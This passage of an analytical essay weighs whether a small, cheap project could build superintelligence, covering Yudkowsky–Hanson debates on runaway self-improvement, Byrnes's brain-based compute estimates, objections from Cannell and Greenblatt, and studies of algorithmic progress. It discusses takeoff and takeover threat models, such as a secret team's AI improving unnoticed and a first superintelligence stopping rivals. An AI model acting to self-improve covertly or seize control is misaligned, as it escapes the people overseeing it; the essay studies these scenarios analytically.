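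Finally, the laboratory needs time. A run the size of Grok 4's takes months even when the developer knows what to do, but Yudkowsky expected the decisive improvements to take weeks or hours. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay written after GPT-4 came out, gives a reason to doubt that a small team's AI could improve that fast. Each big step in self-improvement would probably take a new training run, and the essay assumes that each run would need about ten times the compute of the last. It estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could do about 10²⁶ operations a day. Renting all of them would have cost more than $1 million an hour, and perhaps a tenth were available to rent. There are now far more chips to rent or steal, but rivals also have more. If the essay is right about retraining, the small team's AI would have to compete for chips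 with the companies it is trying to overtake.

### If a cheap route existed, someone might have found it

The same essay argues that every year without a runaway AI is evidence that no vastly cheaper design remains to be found. It compares AI with video games. New hardware appeared every few years, and programmers soon learned to use nearly all of its capacity. No engineer, however clever, could make a modern game engine run on an Atari 2600. If software usually catches up with hardware within a few years, a method thousands of times better than the current one is unlikely to have gone unnoticed for decades.

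How much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability one gave at the start to the existence of a cheap route, and *f* the chance that researchers find it in any one year if it does exist. After *n* years without success, the probability that it exists is

$$\frac{p(1-f)^n}{p(1-f)^n + (1-p)}$$

Start at 50 per cent in 2012, when modern deep learning took off, and count 14 years. If researchers had a 10 per cent chance each year of finding the route, the probability falls to about 19 per cent. If they had a 1 per cent chance, it only falls to about 46 per cent. (These inputs are invented, but they show why two reasonable people can look at the same 14 years and disagree.)

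Sutton's history suggests that researchers would probably have found a huge saving in computing if one existed. For decades computing was so scarce that many able AI researchers spent their careers looking for methods that used little of it. Since 2012, however, most of the field has worked on neural networks that suit graphics chips, and chip designers have increasingly built for those networks. Few people would have worked on designs that run badly on such chips. The long search is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge saving close to present methods, but much weaker evidence against one from methods that hardly anyone has tried.

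### A weaker version first

Hanson also thinks that advanced AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he bases this on a comparison between intelligence and living things and industry, which advance through lots of little changes. Citation data could change his mind. He writes in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that if a few machine learning papers collected an unusually large share of the citations, that would suggest that the field advances in bigger jumps than others do.

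The firsts in the table mostly fit his expectation. OpenAI released GPT-2, a smaller model of the same kind, more than a year before GPT-3. An earlier AlphaFold won the main protein-prediction contest in 2018, and Google DeepMind's systems reached a silver-medal score at the mathematics olympiad a year before the gold. But a warning only helps if somebody acts on it. Any large technology company could have read the GPT-2 paper in 2019 and trained a much larger model, yet for a good while only OpenAI had a model like GPT-3.

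All of those weaker versions were public, too. Hanson suggested in 2008 that an AI which took two years to grow might become visible after one, leaving the world a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but has been done before. He also doubted that a weaker version would have to look impressive. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and nobody watching chimpanzees would have predicted science. A hidden team might go from a weak program to a formidable one within a year, without producing anything in between that an outsider would notice.

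### Leading and following

Even if large projects always come first, small ones may still follow, sometimes quickly. In December 2021 a group centred on a Munich university published a way to generate images with much less computing, by having the network work on a compressed version of the picture. The start-up Stability AI paid for chips to develop this into Stable Diffusion, which came out in August 2022, four months after DALL·E 2. The training run cost about $600,000. For superintelligence, coming second might not matter if the first one had already transformed the world or its owner could stop others from building their own. If neither were true, the large-project view would apply only to who builds superintelligence first, and a small project might still build it later.

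Its evidence also comes almost entirely from deep learning, which needs more computing than some other kinds of AI. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on deep learning biases them towards finding computing important. The human brain is the obvious comparison, because it reached human intelligence without a data centre. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* puts a brain's first 32 years at between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, and estimates that training an equivalent network on graphics chips would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. The author uses these figures to argue against a runaway AI, and expects the first human-level system to need a machine of GPT-4's class or larger. Yet the $10 million project, with about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, falls within the estimated training range.

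## The case that a different kind of AI would need little computing power

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks that even the bottom of that range is too high. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he guesses that a better learning algorithm could reach human level with about a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or 2 × 10²² operations, and that one gaming graphics card might be enough. He doesn't dispute that language models are expensive, but he thinks they are the wrong kind of AI, so their cost is weak evidence about the cost of superintelligence.

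### The brain as proof that the method exists

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random connections and learns to see, speak and reason. Yudkowsky argues that the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, an argument that doesn't depend on Byrnes being right about the cortex.

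One objection to that argument is that a short program can take a lot of computing power to run. Byrnes answers that the brain runs such a program on about as much power as a light bulb.

He thinks language models don't have this algorithm. His test is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, as groups of people sometimes do. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which produces results quickly but, in his view, stops producing gains near the limit of what people already know. People also learn differently. Someone who pilots an unfamiliar robot gets much better within hours, without anyone running a research project first.

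Byrnes argues that at least one powerful learning algorithm must still be unknown. His main reason is that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's layers do, and nobody has turned any of them into a program that does what a cortex does. He concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years, although he can name a few that did, such as wheels on suitcases.

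This doesn't quite follow, because the brain might be running a relative of something researchers already use, in a form they don't recognise. A commenter under the post cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning researchers have already discovered many of the cortex's methods. The commenter also says that several newer network designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which could mean that they all depend mainly on scale.

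### The last thirty person-years

Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to look irrelevant until very late. He guesses that once it does anything that impresses people, superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, researchers, most of them AIs, put in millions of person-years to make the same progress. A team of ten could do 30 person-years of work in three years. Byrnes expects this stage to last two years at most, and wouldn't rule out a single training run that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent.

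Byrnes's reason is that the new AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero learned chess and Go without human games. A language model becomes useful early because it can repeat what people have written. The new AI couldn't do this, so most of the difficulty would come before it could do anything that language models can't. After that, developers could enlarge it, speed it up, or run many copies that share what they learn.

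Byrnes's argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't depend on the AI redesigning itself. He expects recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve, to be so low over this stretch that ordinary human effort would be enough. He argues that the important part is already over by the time an AI can do excellent AI research.

The 30 person-years cover only the small final project, not the search for the algorithm that comes before it. Byrnes says people have already spent decades and billions of dollars on that search, and he guesses that it will take another 5 to 25 years.

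Byrnes thinks that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. A project that cost so little wouldn't need investors or early customers, so it might never release a product. Byrnes expects the crucial work to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results and code. Such a project could go unnoticed without being secret, because nobody thought it was worth watching.

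### Counting the brain's operations

The gaming card comes from Byrnes's earlier essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith on the computing power of the brain. Neurons pass signals to one another through connections called synapses. A signal crossing a synapse does a job somewhat like that of one parameter in an artificial network, so one can count the crossings and ask how much arithmetic each is worth:

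$$\text{brain speed} = \text{synapses} \times \frac{\text{signals}}{\text{synapse} \times \text{second}} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{signal}}$$

Carlsmith estimates that the human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each passes 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and that each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Byrnes uses the lower figures for synapses and FLOP per signal, and settles on at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The Nvidia RTX 4090, the best gaming card of early 2023, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

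He considers this generous, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't have to imitate its neurons. Exact imitation can take far more computing power, as emulators of old game consoles show. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, yet a programmer who tried to reproduce its hardware exactly struggled to make the games run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC. Less exact emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s.

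To get from speed to training, treat a person's first 20 years as the training run. That is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so on Byrnes's figure

$$10^{14} \times 6.3 \times 10^{8} \approx 6 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

The costs below assume, as before, H100s at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour.

| Brain speed (FLOP per second) | Operations in 20 years | Compared with Grok 4's training | Rental cost |
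|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 6 × 10²¹ | 1/80,000 | $9,000 |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's upper bound) | 6 × 10²² | 1/8,000 | $90,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 1/800 | $900,000 |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's range) | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1/8 | $90 million |

The $10 million project can pay for a lifetime of brain operations at up to about 10¹⁶ operations per second, which covers all but the top tenfold of Carlsmith's range. So if a lifetime of brain operations is the right measure of the computing needed, a small team already has enough, and the brain's exact speed hardly matters. The better objections to Byrnes are about whether that measure is right.

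Byrnes's suggestion of a single gaming card is harder to defend. At the speed he quotes, the card would take more than seven years to perform 2 × 10²² operations, though he suggests "many months". He actually expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At 40 per cent utilisation, ten H100s would take about two months and cost $28,000. The $10 million project could afford that 360 times.

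Memory is a problem too. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, more than the card's 24, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised some 9,000 books. He still kept his estimate of a 75 per cent chance that one such card could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, once developers had spent a few years making it efficient.

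### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that training would take more like 1,000 graphics chips, mainly because the brain's memory is so much larger than a chip's. A hobbyist couldn't afford that many, but the $10 million project could.

Cannell's more important claim is that the brain is about as efficient as it can be without giving up something else, such as speed or compactness. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced similar solutions in distantly related animals. Researchers have since arrived at the same general solution, neural networks, which gives him another reason to doubt that there is an undiscovered design that needs far less computing power.

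Part of this argument responds to Yudkowsky, who holds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionth of that is less than one electronvolt, which he considers too little for a reliable computation of that kind. But Byrnes's case requires only a machine that matches the brain, and the brain being very efficient wouldn't rule that out.

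Byrnes and Cannell disagree about how the brain's operations translate to a chip. A silent synapse uses almost no energy, while a graphics chip usually does the multiplication whether or not the number matters. Cannell therefore counts the brain's 10¹⁴ operations as perhaps 10¹⁶ of the kind that chips do well, a hundred times Byrnes's figure. He also thinks that today's networks already work on broadly the same principles as the brain. If so, the largest training runs should by now have produced something close to human intelligence, since Grok 3 and Grok 4 both exceeded the 10²⁶ operations at the top of his range. Byrnes disputes that they have.

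### What evolution had already done

Evolution has already shaped a baby's brain before birth. If it did much of the learning, counting only the operations of one lifetime leaves out most of the computation. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that the whole evolutionary history of nervous systems involved around 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4 and more than anyone could pay for.

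Developers wouldn't necessarily have to repeat evolution's search. Selection through the survival and death of animals is an extremely wasteful way to search, and whatever it produced had to fit in the genome. People might discover the same tricks with far less effort, or work them out by studying brains.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 reply to Byrnes, makes a more moderate form of the objection. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a frontier language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, and many people conclude that the brain must have a far better algorithm. The essay argues that most of the difference comes from the knowledge people bring to a task. In a 2018 experiment, players finished a simple platform game in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 when the researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects.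 Much of the players' apparent speed at learning had come from recognising familiar objects.

Players learned most of that during their own lives, though, so the count of a lifetime's operations includes it and leaves out only what evolution built in. The essay points out that some AI systems learn from less experience by rehearsing in an internal model of the world, which takes extra computing. If human imagination works the same way, the 6 × 10²² operations already include it.

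The essay also attributes people's efficient learning to the brain's size. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, and larger networks generally learn more from the same data. But in the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, the loss due to limited data, *B*/*D*^β, doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It is about nine times as large for 100 million words as for GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. Size alone can't make up for that difference unless the brain follows a different law, which would tend to support Byrnes.

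A child also learns from sights and sounds, and counting those might make its total experience as large as a language model's training data. Byrnes answers in the comments that people born deafblind are about as intelligent as anyone else, although they miss nearly all of those sights and sounds. He also says his low estimate of the computing power needed depends mainly on how many operations the brain performs, and much less on how little data people need.

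The essay concludes that training human-level AI will probably take at least a thousand times as much computing as the best consumer graphics card can provide. A thousand times Byrnes's 2 × 10²² is 2 × 10²⁵, about the size of GPT-4's training run. At $2 an hour, that costs $28 million, which is too much for a small project, but hundreds of companies could afford it.

### Would a large project get there first anyway?

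Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a different objection in a comment under Byrnes's post. He argues that even if superintelligence will eventually fit on a gaming card, as Byrnes claims, the first working version of the new method will be inefficient, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. Somebody with a large cluster will still be able to run it. Greenblatt therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with far more hardware will have trained an AI that does much of the work of AI research.

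He also doubts that a simple idea is quick to perfect. He says one could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet it took many years of research to get from there to today's models. Another commenter adds that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, get a mediocre AI, and still have a lot of work left. A third commenter replies that people copying a finished design may not add the parts in a useful order. Someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until they added the last piece.

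Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make the method useful sooner and let everyone watch it improve. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere. For example, when Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words in similar situations wouldn't help her learn. Greenblatt replies that developers only need to find some way to use the data, which seems a modest requirement given how much they would gain.

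They also disagree about how much compute lies between human and superhuman ability. From the training record of AlphaGo Zero, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much. He measures this in standard deviations of human ability, with the skilled player 2 above the median and the superhuman one 7.5. For AI matching the best people at other work he expects slower returns, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. If that rate held all the way, the same climb would take

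$$10^{(7.5 - 2)/1.2} \approx 38{,}000$$

times the compute. Suppose that Byrnes's 2 × 10²² operations produce an AI at the level of a skilled professional. With a factor of 300, superintelligence takes 6 × 10²⁴, and the $10 million project can just afford it. With 38,000, it takes about 8 × 10²⁶, which is more than Grok 4. A cheap human-level AI therefore doesn't guarantee a cheap superintelligence, unless clever changes to the design can replace most of the extra computing. Byrnes thinks they can.

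### Language models since June 2025

Byrnes bases his case on the premise that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. He does not argue for this premise. He also expected language models to remain a mundane research aid, comparable to a programmer's editing software. That second prediction now looks wrong. Within a year Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and by summer 2026 language models had produced new results on open mathematical problems.

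In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes still argues that even if reinforcement learning took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information in a model, with the rest coming from imitation. One reader objects that this small part may matter most, since a program for learning can be 500 lines long. Byrnes also observes that mathematicians can quickly follow language models' new proofs with concepts they already have. AlphaZero, by contrast, went far beyond what people had learned about chess and Go over centuries, and he sees nothing comparable from language models.

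He admits that his supposed limit is hard to turn into predictions. He is confident that language models won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours, but that is compatible with nearly everything they might do in the next few years. No AI has yet passed his test of building a billion-dollar company unaided. The idea that something is missing also has some independent support. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data, and suspects that developers have mostly given them more and better data.

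Byrnes says he isn't sure he would care if language models found the new algorithm, because the same dangers would follow. But it would matter a great deal to a small team, because the companies with the best models and the most chips to run them on would have the best chance of finding the algorithm first.

### Tiny models and expensive start-ups

Small networks have recently done surprisingly well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids and must infer the rule. In 2025 the start-up Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters and scored about 40 per cent on the first version of the test, beating several large language models of the time. A few months later a researcher at Samsung's laboratory in Montreal simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters (GPT-3 has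 25,000 times as many), and reported a score of about 45 per cent. Training the tiny model took about three days on four H100s, which would cost around $600 to rent.

Both models repeatedly revise a draft answer with the same small network, so they get many steps of computation out of few parameters. However, they can't hold a conversation or write a program, and they were trained on puzzles of the same kind as those in the test. On the harder second version of the test, the Tiny Recursive Model scored only about 8 per cent. The organisers of ARC-AGI found that the earlier model's brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little, and that most of the gain came from the repeated revision and the way the model was trained. Large language models have since come close to solving the first version. The tiny models are good evidence that a new design can enormously reduce the computing power needed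 for a narrow skill, but there is no sign yet that it can do the same for general ability.

Researchers who have left the large companies to pursue new ideas act as though they need a lot of money. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company had about ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion, which it planned to spend on computing power and staff, and it raised another $2 billion in 2025. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of human text, which is close to what Byrnes has in mind. It raised about $1 billion in 2026. Both companies began as small projects by headcount, but their budgets are at least a hundred times too large to count as small.

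This is weaker evidence than it looks. Famous founders can raise billions whether or not they need the money, and they may want chips more for experiments than for a single large training run. A team that believed it needed only ten H100s would have little reason to seek investors, so it wouldn't appear in the news.

### How far the record should move anyone

One can put rough numbers on all this. Take three hypotheses: that a small team could build superintelligence with methods like today's, that it needs a large project whatever the method, and that some method not yet found will need little computing. Give each a prior probability of one third. Then ask how likely the record from 2020 to 2026 would be if each were true. With *L* for that likelihood and equal priors, Bayes' rule gives

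$$P(H_i \mid \text{record}) = \frac{L_i}{L_1 + L_2 + L_3}$$

The likelihoods here are invented. The first is 0.05, because if current methods suited small teams, one of them would probably have led the field at some point since GPT-3. The second is 0.9, because we would expect large projects to lead. For the third, 0.6 seems reasonable. Large projects would lead in that world too until someone found the method that needs little computing power, but there was some chance that someone would have found it by now. The resulting probabilities are about 3, 58 and 39 per cent.

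The third likelihood is the hardest to choose, and the answer changes with it:

| Likelihood of the record if a cheap method remains to be found | Small team, current methods | Large project needed | Later method needs little compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 58% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 72% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 86% | 10% |

The first hypothesis does badly in every row. The last column gives only the probability that a method that needs little computing power exists, and a large company might still find it first.

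The priors matter even more. Someone who initially thought the third hypothesis a tenth as likely as each of the others would raise its probability from 5 per cent to 6 using the 0.6. Someone who initially thought it ten times as likely as each of the others, as Byrnes might, would go from 83 per cent to 86.

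## Whether better algorithms help small developers as much as large ones

Byrnes's cheap learning algorithm is hypothetical, but researchers keep finding better ways to train ordinary language models, and a small team can use any that they publish. If an improvement cuts everyone's computing needs by the same factor, the small team stays as far behind the frontier as before. If the factor grows with the size of the training run, large developers gain more, and each such improvement puts the small team further behind.

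### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of progress in training methods. By its estimate, better methods cut the training compute needed for a given result about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving it roughly every eight months.

They didn't retrain old models to find this out. They collected more than 200 test results from language models of different ages and sizes, and fitted scaling laws in which parameters and data become more valuable every year. In outline:

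$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{gt})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{ht})^{\beta}}$$

This is the law from Hoffmann and colleagues with the date *t*, in years, added. The rates *g* and *h* describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Training compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(*g*+*h*). If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, that factor is about 2.8.

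By assumption, the gain in this equation depends only on the date, so a student with one chip gets the same 2.8 a year as a company with 10,000 chips.

Anson Ho, the first author, has since written an essay for Epoch AI about possible flaws in such estimates. His equation treats every developer's methods as equally good on a given date. He calls one critic's argument that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He also thinks that some improvements may work better in larger runs. Since runs grew enormously over the same years, that effect would appear in the equation as progress over time.

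### Taking a modern network apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the factor of 22,000. They took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped single parts for alternatives, mostly older ones, and measured how many times more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss. That factor is the better part's compute-equivalent gain. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text had a gain of 1.44. Moving the step that rescales the numbers inside the network had a gain of 1.87, and a better rule for adjusting the parameters had a gain of 1.67. Several other changes made almost no difference.

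The combined gain is also smaller than the product of the separate gains. That product, including the switch from an older kind of network, is 21.7, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with the older network directly, the transformer needed only 7.9 times less compute. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T. Testing a modern car by swapping in old parts one at a time would therefore overrate every modern part.

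Some improvements were hard to test in such small networks, so the paper uses rough figures for them from other papers. These improvements are better data, better ways to split text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Including them brings the total to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### One improvement at two budgets

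Most of the missing factor, they argue, comes from two changes whose gains grow with the size of the run. The larger is the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss, and fitted a curve to each:

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 74.9\,C^{-0.089}$$

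The transformer here has parts like those of 2017. Its exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows.

Suppose that two developers switch from LSTMs to transformers. One has 10¹⁶ FLOP of compute, about 25 seconds of work for an H100. Its transformer gets to within 74.9 × (10¹⁶)^−0.089 ≈ 2.82 of the floor. Solving 39.7 *C*^−0.067 = 2.82 gives *C* ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷, so an LSTM would have needed about 14 times as much compute for the same result. The other developer has 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the typical training compute of a notable model in 2023.

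| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Transformer's loss above the floor | 2.82 | 0.81 |
| Compute an LSTM would need to match it | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Gain from switching | 14 | 1,400 |

The second developer gains a hundred times more from the same invention. In general, the gain grows as *C* to the power 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in budget.

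The other change corrected a mistaken 2020 recommendation by OpenAI researchers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model about 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that both should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this case. The two rules give nearly the same result for the small runs that the OpenAI researchers had tested, but they diverge as runs get larger.

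Gundlach and colleagues credit a factor of 352 to the transformer at the 2023 budget, as developers trained it before the correction, and 3.7 to the correction. (Together these make about 1,300. The table has 1,400 because the published constants are rounded.) Everything else contributes 2.6, and the total is about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, they divide the credit by logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 352 + \ln 3.7}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.88$$

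So two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain they can reconstruct. That reconstructed gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, perhaps because of better data or many small improvements they didn't test.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a steady yearly rate of algorithmic progress doesn't require a steady supply of ideas. If nobody had invented anything after the transformer and developers had only built larger runs, the saving relative to an LSTM would still have risen every year. They calculate that, on the historical trend in compute, a mixture-of-experts transformer appears to improve by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because on their assumptions it is always twice as efficient as the ordinary one. For a developer who stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that a decade of better algorithms was worth a factor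 of perhaps 20, which is less than the 32 that better hardware provided.

These results come from very small networks. The largest had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Anson Ho describes the step from there to frontier budgets as "heroically extrapolating". The result depends heavily on the difference between two small exponents. If that difference is 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the curves are held to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to about 36,000. Few people have tried to train very large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The two changes still make up most of the total gain in all of these variations, so that finding is more reliable than any of the individual factors.

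### What 809 models suggest

One can also look at the models that developers have actually released. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, gathered 809 of them from October 2022 to March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. With *y* as the score, they fitted

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + 0.79\,\log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{remainder}$$

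The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predicted accuracy from exceeding 100 per cent. The period term measures what all developers gained from shared progress, and the developer term measures how much better or worse one company does than others across all periods. The remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model.

We can convert any of these terms into an equivalent amount of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first year of the data and the last period, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Developers differ by more than that. Microsoft gets as much out of its compute as a typical small developer would get out of 61 times the amount, while DeepSeek's factor is only 2.3. Models from the same developer also differ, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

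Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier to compute. Their two main examples are Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The log-odds were 2.5 higher for GPT-4.5 than for Llama 2 70B, but their figures imply an increase of 2.9 from the extra compute alone.

But those figures rely on outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10²⁵, about 60 times lower. With that number and the same coefficient, extra compute explains only about 1.5 of the 2.5. This is a rough result, because redoing the whole fit would also change the coefficient. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. The evidence therefore supports a large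 role for compute, though 80 to 90 per cent may be too precise.

Better methods mattered much more for reaching a low, fixed score. The smallest training run that a major developer used to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for lucky guesses, shrank 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues include small developers, the fall is close to 8,000-fold.

Some of this saving relies on compute already used to train larger models. The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model of its own and retraining what was left. Training the 15-billion-parameter original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the model at the start of the comparison took. Microsoft's small Phi models likewise learn largely from text generated by larger models, so their factor of 61 probably reflects some of the compute used to train those. The smallest of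 several hundred models to pass a threshold will usually be an outlier, so the 8,000 figure is a poor guide to what an ordinary team could expect.

The data also end before most reasoning models came out, and Mertens and colleagues excluded the ten that they had. Since then the frontier has moved in a way that fits their account less well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. From families of Llama models that Meta had trained with the same methods at different sizes, they estimated how much ability extra compute buys. By that measure, going from 2.09 to 2.65 through compute alone would take about 28 times as much, or anywhere from 16 to 106 times depending on the family. Yet Epoch AI believes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. (GPT-5 does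 use more computing to answer a question.)

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year. They assumed that the gain was the same at every size, so their estimate doesn't show whether small developers shared in that fall. Their measure of ability covers a wide enough range of models that it could in principle have settled the question, but they acknowledge that they had too little data to test it.

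### Better data or better algorithms

A lot of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better data. In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. His best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, which would make the newer model a million times more efficient, but the two designs look too similar to explain a gain that large. Meanwhile, developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text, text written by other models, and material from paid experts, and the leading companies now spend billions of dollars on data. Ho thinks better data accounts for much of the gain and scale-dependent improvements for much of the rest, though he isn't sure the two together explain all of it.

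Byrnes (2026) comes to a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, changes to the learning algorithm have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He attributes the remaining progress to better data, methods for handling long texts, new abilities that aren't just efficiency gains, and engineering that makes better use of the chips.

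Byrnes tests this on nanochat, a small model that anyone can train for about $73 and that matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, which he guesses breaks down into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of the fall came from the switch from LSTMs. Even without the cheaper hardware, training became about 100 times cheaper for a developer with a tiny budget, a considerably larger gain than Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would suggest.

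Commenters under Byrnes's post object that he relies too much on those experiments. One lists 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, including the Muon optimizer, which the commenter credits with a twofold gain by itself. A member of the Gundlach team replies that the team was trying to explain an estimate that stops in 2023, and that it considers some of the later techniques important. Another commenter thinks the experiments were too small to detect some improvements.

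The first commenter also points to Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021. Gopher matched the score of two families of 2023 models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, and its published method has no obvious trick that explains the difference. Byrnes thinks data may explain it, since DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. If so, Gopher's advantage came from data that a small team couldn't download.

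The large companies claim to have found much larger gains. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods made training about four times as efficient each year, counting many small improvements, some twofold ones and an occasional tenfold one. Byrnes suspects that some of these gains are counted twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 per cent of their peak speed, then drop to 40 per cent when it buys more, because they spend more time waiting for each other. If its engineers get back to 60, the company may record a 1.5-fold improvement, although it has only managed to use the chips it bought. Published figures support him, since reported utilisation in large runs has stayed between about 30 and 55 per cent since 2019. A team with 2,000 chips misses little without such improvements, because its chips spend less time waiting for each other.

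### What a small team can expect

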